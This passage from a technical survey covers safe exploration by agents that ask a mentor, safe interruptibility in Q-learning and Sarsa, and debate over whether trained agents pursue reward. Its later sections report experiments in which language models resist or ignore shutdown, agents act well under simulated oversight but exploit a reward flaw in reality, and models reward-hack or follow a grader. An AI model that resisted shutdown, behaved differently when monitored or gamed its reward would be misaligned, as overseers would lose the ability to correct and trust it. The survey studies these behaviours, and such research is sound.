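A similar theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. The results apply to several known designs, including Inq. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq as more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

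The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it covers only agents with a guarantee in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward need not explore forever. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that this date never comes. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled to between 0 and 1, trying the second action at the first step and returning to the safe one if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and may miss a large reward.

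### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can learn about dangerous actions from a mentor without trying them itself. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its action. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. When the mentor isn't choosing, Mentee maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs.

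"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" describes Mentee, an agent that explores by deferring to a mentor. It proves that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of deferring approaches 0. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more by doing so, and because it starts with finite uncertainty, it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever.

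Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 gridworld with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe when it acts on its own beliefs, since it could still generalise badly and walk into a trap.

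### Payoffs as chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the objective. In each round, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then shows what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so

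regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

A small average loss isn't enough, because a payoff of 0.9999 in every round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach 0 as the number of rounds T grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks also approaches 0. The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

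To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If the agent faces input x but does what the mentor would do at x′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action at x by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Without such an assumption, a single deviation from the mentor could be certain death.

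Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that any algorithm that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret approaching 1. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor is certain to avoid one.

The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the greatest risk in the middle. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from a mentor's answer in one of them.

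For example, suppose there are a million rounds with random inputs, 10,000 sections and L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there, so it chooses the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. Each of these choices has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

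The positive theorem assumes the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. The theorem uses two measures of complexity, which are simplest to define for two actions.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary picks an input, sees the learner's guess and announces the correct action, but its answers must all fit a single policy in the class. A class of 1,024 policies has a dimension of at most 10, because a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining policies rules out at least half of them with each mistake.

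The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every possible combination of actions. Policies that choose action 1 above some cutoff and action 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because no such policy chooses 1 for a lower input and 0 for a higher one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the range where the cutoff might still be.

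The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or both a finite VC dimension and some randomness in the inputs. The randomness must ensure that, for some σ > 0, no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, which prevents an adversary from choosing exact inputs.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. It also keeps a list of unfamiliar inputs and the mentor's answers to them. A round then goes as follows:

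1. With probability p, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows it, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest input on its list for which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is more than a distance r away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the list.
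4. If the input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action without asking.

The algorithm fixes p and r in advance, based on T and the number n of dimensions in the input:

p = T^(−1/(4n + 2)) and r = T^(−2/(2n + 1))

With one dimension and a million rounds, p is 0.1 and r is 0.0001. Suppose a policy proposes action 1 at input 0.52340. The agent acts if the mentor chose action 1 at 0.52335, but asks if the nearest input where the mentor chose action 1 was 0.52100.

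Steps 1 and 2 limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and step 3 limits how much each one can cost. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n + 1)) mistakes, or 100 in this example. Each costs at most L × r, or 0.0001 for L = 1. The agent still makes 100 mistakes, but its chance of surviving them is now about 99% instead of 37%. In general, the theorem gives

regret: at most of order T^(−1/(2n + 1)) × log T

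queries: at most of order T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) × log T

with further factors for L, σ, the dimension of the policy class and the spread of the inputs.

These rates are slow when inputs have many dimensions. With n = 10 and a million rounds, p is 0.72, so the agent asks in most rounds even without counting its questions about unfamiliar inputs. Reducing p to 0.1 would take 10⁴² rounds.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

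In the 2024 model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. Regret here compares the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts separately, so an agent that enters a trap in the first round is still compared with a mentor who avoided it and keeps earning reward.

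The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three steps, called reductions:

1. Start with an algorithm that learns the correct action after every round. Ask the mentor at random in about k of the T rounds, and let the algorithm learn only from those. Its bound on prediction mistakes grows by a factor of about T/k.
2. Follow this algorithm in familiar states and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As before, this limits the cost of each mistake, so the total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.
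3. Use the same algorithm in the MDP. Its regret there is at most T + 1 times its bound on catastrophe regret.

The last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Some of these functions measure how far an action changes the probabilities of the next states. The guarantee therefore limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's. If each round's reward is between 0 and 1 and the bound on catastrophe regret is 0.001 over 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 10 units of reward.

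Local generalization now applies to transitions. If the agent does in one state what the mentor would do in a similar state, the probabilities of the next states can change by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable representation has to place these two spots far apart.

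The final bounds on regret and queries both grow like

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

apart from logarithms and other factors. Over a million rounds, this is 3% of T for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires exact distances between states, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and whether trained networks can provide one is a separate question.

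### Pessimism about plausible worlds

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses its beliefs instead of distances to decide when to ask. It has a prior over models of the world. It collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 0.95, and then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

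To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. The agent asks when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is 0 whatever it does.

In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches 0. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

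Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that the agent's models can describe, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is this model's prior probability divided by w.

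The agent's observations before the event cannot distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until then. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the gloomy model. A plan that immediately causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

Designers don't need to know what the catastrophe is. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β has to be at least 0.9999999 to keep the bound at or below 1%. The agent is just as reluctant to cause harmless or useful events for the first time. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable for all but very simple sets of models, and their performance results give no estimate of how long learning takes.

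### Delegating to a sane advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning compares the agent with an optimal policy instead of the mentor's policy. This requires stronger assumptions about the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. In every state, a "sane" advisor takes only actions that preserve the best attainable long-run value, and takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability.

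The agent considers finitely many hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and the environment has finitely many states. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. It takes an action directly only if every remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor might take it too. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose.

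An advisor that chooses the best action 1% of the time may perform badly, but it still shows the agent which actions are safe, and the agent can then work out which of these is best. As γ approaches 1, the agent's regret as a share of the maximum possible shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ = 0.9999, these factors are 0.1 and 10. Both bounds also contain a factor that rises steeply with the number of hypotheses.

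| Agent | When it asks | What its performance is compared with | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | When it expects to learn more | The mentor, in the limit | A prior that includes the true environment and the mentor's policy |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | When the mentor might do much better than its own worst case, or that worst case is 0 | The mentor, in the limit | A prior that includes the true environment and the mentor's policy |
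| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | When it isn't sure that an action is safe | An optimal policy | Finitely many states and hypotheses, and a sane advisor |
| Catastrophe avoider (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | At random, and when an input is unfamiliar | The mentor's chance of survival | A learnable policy class and local generalization |
| MDP learner (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | At random, and when a state is unfamiliar | The mentor's total reward | The same, with local generalization for transitions |

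### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy's reward is positive at one fully familiar input and changes only gradually with distance from that input.

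An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This happens, for example, if the reward is 1 minus the distance, and the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, because the average distance is then infinite. Caution is not always enough, however. If every input is at distance T, a single experiment can lose about as much as the agent could gain in all T rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

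Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the distance exceeds ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. At shorter distances, it divides the inputs into small bins and acts in each bin until it has strong evidence that the average reward there is negative. It is therefore as optimistic as UCB, but only where no single mistake can do too much harm.

The agent's regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. However, with one-dimensional inputs, the main term of the bound is T^(2/3) × (ln T)², which is about 1.9 million for a million rounds. Even without constant factors, this is more than the agent could lose by always abstaining.

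### Asking for help and accepting shutdown

The mentor theorems, except for Kosoy's, guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent with a 59% chance has a regret of 0.01. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

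Querying fades because there is a limited amount to learn. Mentee's uncertainty is finite, and a finite number of examples can cover a limited region of inputs at a given spacing. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks less as it gets older. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithms, p depends on T and stays the same throughout a run, so querying fades only in the sense that an agent designed for a longer run asks in a smaller share of its rounds.

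Like the uncertain agent in the off-switch game, these agents ask because they lack information, and they decide when to ask. None of the models lets the mentor interrupt an agent that hasn't asked, so a low query rate is not evidence of how the agent would respond to an unwelcome order. An agent that asks also doesn't have to follow the answer. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a learner takes a penalty for each expert answer it requests and learns how to correct those answers.

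Designers could model shutdown by including the button in the state. If the mentor always stops when somebody presses it, the agent should learn to do the same, and it should ask the mentor the first time if the situation looks unfamiliar. But pressing the button may barely change what the agent observes, so local generalization can hold with a moderate L only if the representation places "pressed" and "not pressed" far apart.

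Pessimism could even give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If nobody has ever shut the agent down, one of its plausible models may predict zero reward forever after the first shutdown. Disabling the shutdown button would also be unprecedented and so look just as bad, but the agent might instead use familiar means, such as avoiding tasks that tend to make people press the button.

An agent that leaves unfamiliar choices to a mentor can avoid some disasters that the same person would fail to prevent with an off switch. The switch helps only if the person recognises the danger in time. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, yet be very unlikely to carry it out because it is so complex.

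## From finite tables to trained neural networks

The mentor algorithms require exact distances between states, and most of the earlier theorems require an agent that acts optimally in a known MDP. Developers instead build current AI systems by training neural networks. In deep reinforcement learning, a network computes each action from its input, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it with rewards for good answers or finished tasks.

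### The assumptions one by one

| Assumption in the theorems | Usual practice | Do the conclusions survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of known states | A network handles all inputs with the same weights | Yes for optimal policies, but there is no proof for what networks learn |
| The agent sees the whole state | A language model sees only text | Not automatically, because states may no longer recur |
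| Exact optimality | Gradual improvement, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Yes for some weaker procedures, but a strong penalty can reverse the count |
| A single discount rate near 1, or average reward | Episodes that end, often with one undiscounted reward | Only weakly when episodes are short |
| The agent pursues the reward function | Reward changes the weights, and the resulting goal is unknown | Disputed |
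| Unlimited exploration | Training covers a tiny share of possible situations | Convergence guarantees no longer apply |

For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite, so the counts over permutations remain valid for optimal policies. But training can't set a network's action in each state separately, because adjusting the network for one text also changes its behaviour on others.

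An agent that sees only part of the situation can treat its whole history as the state. This restores the Markov property, but a history never repeats, so the agent visits each state at most once. The average-reward theorems of Turner and colleagues count recurrent states, and here there are none. Krakovna and Kramar's swap argument also fails, because it requires a state with more than one discounted visit. A modeller can merge histories that matter equally to the agent, but must first know what matters to the agent.

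Training also doesn't find an exact optimum. Most reward training of language models uses policy gradients, which make the actions in an attempt more likely if it earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. Developers often subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. In a single choice, the best policy under this penalty picks outcome x with probability proportional to

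(starting probability of x) × exp(R(x)/β)

Suppose the outcomes are *off*, *a* and *b*, and the starting model picks *off* with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to these outcomes. With β = 1, the model still picks *off* at least 90% of the time under every assignment. With β = 0.1, *off* remains the most likely outcome under only two of the six, as for an exact maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli's general result does not cover the β = 1 case, because the choice depends on the starting probabilities as well as the rewards.

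Short episodes have an effect similar to impatience. In the four-state example with rewards 0 to 3, no discounting and episodes that end after H moves, 12 permutations of the rewards favour off and 12 favour a when H = 1. When H = 2, 9 favour off, 13 favour a and 2 are tied. From H = 4 onwards, 8 favour off and 16 favour a. These counts cover only what earns the most reward within an episode, and do not determine what a trained model will do in situations that last longer than its training episodes.

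### Interrupting an agent while it learns

The effect of interruptions on learning is a good test of these assumptions because a proof for small tables can be compared with practice. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and people then shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

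The remedy in "Safely Interruptible Agents" is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy instead of a feature of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, even when people keep interrupting it, its own policy eventually becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task.

Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not, and their update rules show why. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, u), the return from taking action u in state s and then continuing. After the agent receives reward r and reaches state s′, both rules move the estimate towards a target:

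Q(s, u) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, u) + α × target

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × max over actions v of Q(s′, v)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, u′)

where u′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is called "off-policy", since it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa "on-policy".

An example based on Orseau and Armstrong's has two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, a gives 1 and b gives 0, and both lead back to state 1. Without interruptions, the best policy is to always take a, for a return of 2. Now suppose people interrupt the agent on half of its visits to state 2 and force it to take b.

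Both tables start with the correct values for the uninterrupted task, so Q(2, a) = 2 and Q(2, b) = 1. The agent takes a in state 1, and people then force it to take b in state 2. The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate for a in state 1 stays at 2. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so with α = 0.1 the same estimate falls from 2 to 1.95. The estimates for state 1 eventually settle as follows.

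| Algorithm | Value of a | Value of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | b |

In this example, Sarsa avoids state 2 whenever the probability of interruption exceeds 0.3. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, replaces u′ in the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. This change leads to the same long-run choices as Q-learning.

### What the convergence proof needs

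The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite table, bounded rewards and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out permanent shutdown, so the result covers only temporary interruptions. The learning rates for each state-action pair must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while exploring less and less over time.

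Constant interruption would prevent this exploration, so the override must sometimes fail. One schedule that works has the agent explore with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and has the override fail with the same probability. The override fails 10% of the time at the hundredth visit and 1% at the ten-thousandth. The chance that the agent explores and the override fails on the same visit is 1/n, and the sum of these chances still grows without limit.

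Deep reinforcement learning does not meet most of these conditions. Training stops after a finite number of steps and never reaches most states. Even without interruptions, Q-learning can diverge when a network replaces the table. Suppose all rewards are 0, and a network with a single positive weight w estimates the value of one state as w and of the next as 2w. At γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8w, so each update there increases w. If the agent updates the first state much more often than the second, the estimates grow without limit, although both true values are 0.

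The target in deep Q-learning still ignores forced actions, but the theorem no longer guarantees what the agent will learn. This doesn't mean that the agent will resist interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which no computer could run, can be safely interruptible on average over time. This agent learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, so it is a counterexample to the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent resist interruption. The agent's override still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly over policies can easily be made safe, and how to make an agent prepare for interruptions it knows are coming.

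### When a supervisor changes the agent's actions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests agents in small mazes, including one where stepping on a button disables an off switch. It attributes the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy and on-policy learning, and lists policy gradients with Sarsa as unsafe without modification. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that this distinction does not explain the difference, because one version of Sarsa is on-policy yet ignores interruptions.

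They add a function to the MDP that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. It can represent an interruption, damage to a robot, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. They then compare four algorithms:

- Q-learning ignores the modifications.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the action its own policy would choose next, like Safe Sarsa, and also ignores them.
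- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed. It takes future modifications into account but not the one affecting its present action.
- Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn more reward, so they take every modification into account.

In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, the agent receives 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it receives 2 and 3, respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

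| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy would choose reality and earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

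Ignoring modifications has a drawback, however. In another maze, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions unreliable. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while the two that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

Standard policy gradient methods score each attempt by the reward it earned, so interruptions affect what the agent learns. In the two-state example, the return from always taking a is now 1.67, compared with 1.8 for always taking b, so training makes b more likely. Developers could discard interrupted attempts, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to bias learning. The warehouse robot, for example, would learn only from trips on dry days.

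### Whether trained agents pursue reward

All these algorithms use reward to change behaviour, but the trained agent may not value reward itself. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally won't. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these were probably about rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button produces reward, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened computations about it. A robot whose goal is to get rubbish into bins might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so could change that goal.

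Turner also rejects the reply that training selects agents for high reward and so must produce agents that want reward. If every rewarded goal in training is red, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red things. Convergence theorems do not settle the matter either, because they guarantee an optimal policy only if the agent explores enough to find every source of reward, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. In 2023, Turner added that the essay concerns policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

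Turner's argument, if correct, undermines any inference from the reward function to the agent's goal, but it does not remove the concern about power. A footnote to the essay cites Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control the reward button to stop people from changing its values. Turner and colleagues' method of counting reward functions could apply to the goals that agents learn, but only with a measure over those goals.

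In the discussion of the essay, Paul Christiano replied that an agent which understands its situation and chooses what it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that merely tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this pressure could be frequent, because when people rate an AI's answers, it can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent which first comes to value the task might avoid the experiences that would teach it to value reward instead.

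A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* concerns agents that learn how to learn. Policy gradients train two networks to choose between two arms, of which only the left gives reward. The first network has no input and learns always to pick left. The second receives its past rewards as input and trains on many tasks in which the rewarded arm can change. If the arms swap after training ends, the first network keeps picking left, while the second fails about five times and then switches, with no change to its weights. Training without a model of the environment has therefore produced a network that tracks reward. But getting reward and completing the task are the same thing here, so the example does not show which the network would choose if they differed.

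Ordinary reward hacking also doesn't show whether a model values reward. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), models trained on human feedback can raise their reward by writing longer answers, and models solving mathematical problems sometimes add correct but unnecessary steps. Both a model that values reward and one that has only learned to write at length would do this.

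Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want, then measure whose preference it follows. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, these versions often followed the grader's preference, and increasingly so as training went on. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged reward hacking increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%.

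This is the strongest evidence against a general claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to how they are graded. It is weaker evidence that models value reward for its own sake, because a model could follow the grader as its best guide to what counts as success. It also does not show how released models behave after safety training.

Models also reason about grading without such prompting. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study this behaviour in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, and OpenAI reports that it increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. It seems rare in ordinary use. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports confirmed cases in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, and suggests that the true rates are higher.

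### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers have also tested directly whether language models allow people to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

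Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad objects that the experiment used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after instructions came from one model.

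Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Saving its work first counted as a failure.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
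| Shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance mention, and shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The last row is the most informative because the resistance disappeared without any new instruction once shutdown no longer stopped the model from finishing its task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was trying to complete its task under unclear instructions and that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

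They don't claim that their wording works everywhere, and Schlatter and colleagues' own clarified prompts worked less well. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication with o4-mini, also found that clear priorities removed the resistance.

In the comments below the post, one reader argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. A co-author replied that this "narrow" form comes from a goal the user has just set, so the user can remove it with another instruction. A goal learned in training would be harder to override, and neither experiment shows that such a goal exists.

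### Shutdown requests in the middle of real work

Newer models have done well on a broader test, although none was perfect. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding and computer tasks and into real developers' sessions. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for 63,000 tests.

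The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. A separate set of tests gave the models no way to check requests, and another hid false requests in files or query results that the models read while working.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
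|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests to stop are unsigned, a model may ignore them because they could come from an impostor. Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests and stopped for only one false request. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine requests but stopped for most false ones. This resembles the off-switch game, in which an agent has less reason to defer when the human's signal is unreliable.

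Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure, since 61% of failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models' stated reason was that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received an order to stop because its token budget was running out, it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason.

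The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average scores were 0.95 and 0.98 for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. Real deployment transcripts scored 0.81, so the developers' sessions looked about as much like tests as real use did.

### Comparing behaviour with the theorems

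Turner and colleagues' theorem counts reward functions, while these experiments count responses from particular trained models. A model that resists shutdown in 90% of runs may have one goal that happens to require staying on, and a model that never resists may have learned to obey. Neither result changes how many permutations of a reward function favour shutdown for an optimal agent, or shows that training produces goals in proportion to that count.

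The experiments do provide evidence about the steps between theorem and prediction. If avoiding shutdown is a means to an end, it should disappear when shutdown no longer interferes with that end, and in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's control experiment it did. If trained models generalised at random from their training, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, a sentence about priorities would be unlikely to raise compliance from 7% to 100%. However, these models have seen many instructions in training, so the result is weak evidence about how they would behave in situations unlike those they were trained on.

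Thornley's First Theorem concerns whether an agent would prevent or cause a shutdown request. ShutdownMod measures only what happens after the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would score as fully compliant. Schlatter and colleagues' setting is closer to the theorem's because the model could tamper with the shutdown mechanism.

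A more direct test of retargetability would train many copies of one starting model, each with a different permutation of the rewards over outcomes, and count how many avoid shutdown in a new situation. Repeating the test with different penalties for diverging from the starting model would show how strongly that model's existing behavior affects the result. The DReST experiments did not test this because they compared two reward designs instead of permutations within one reward function's orbit.

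## Common misreadings of the theorems

Most mistakes about these theorems come from reading a technical word in its ordinary sense or dropping a condition, which results in a claim that nobody has proved. Papers from 2026 and the abstract of Turner's thesis contain examples.

### Technical words with everyday meanings

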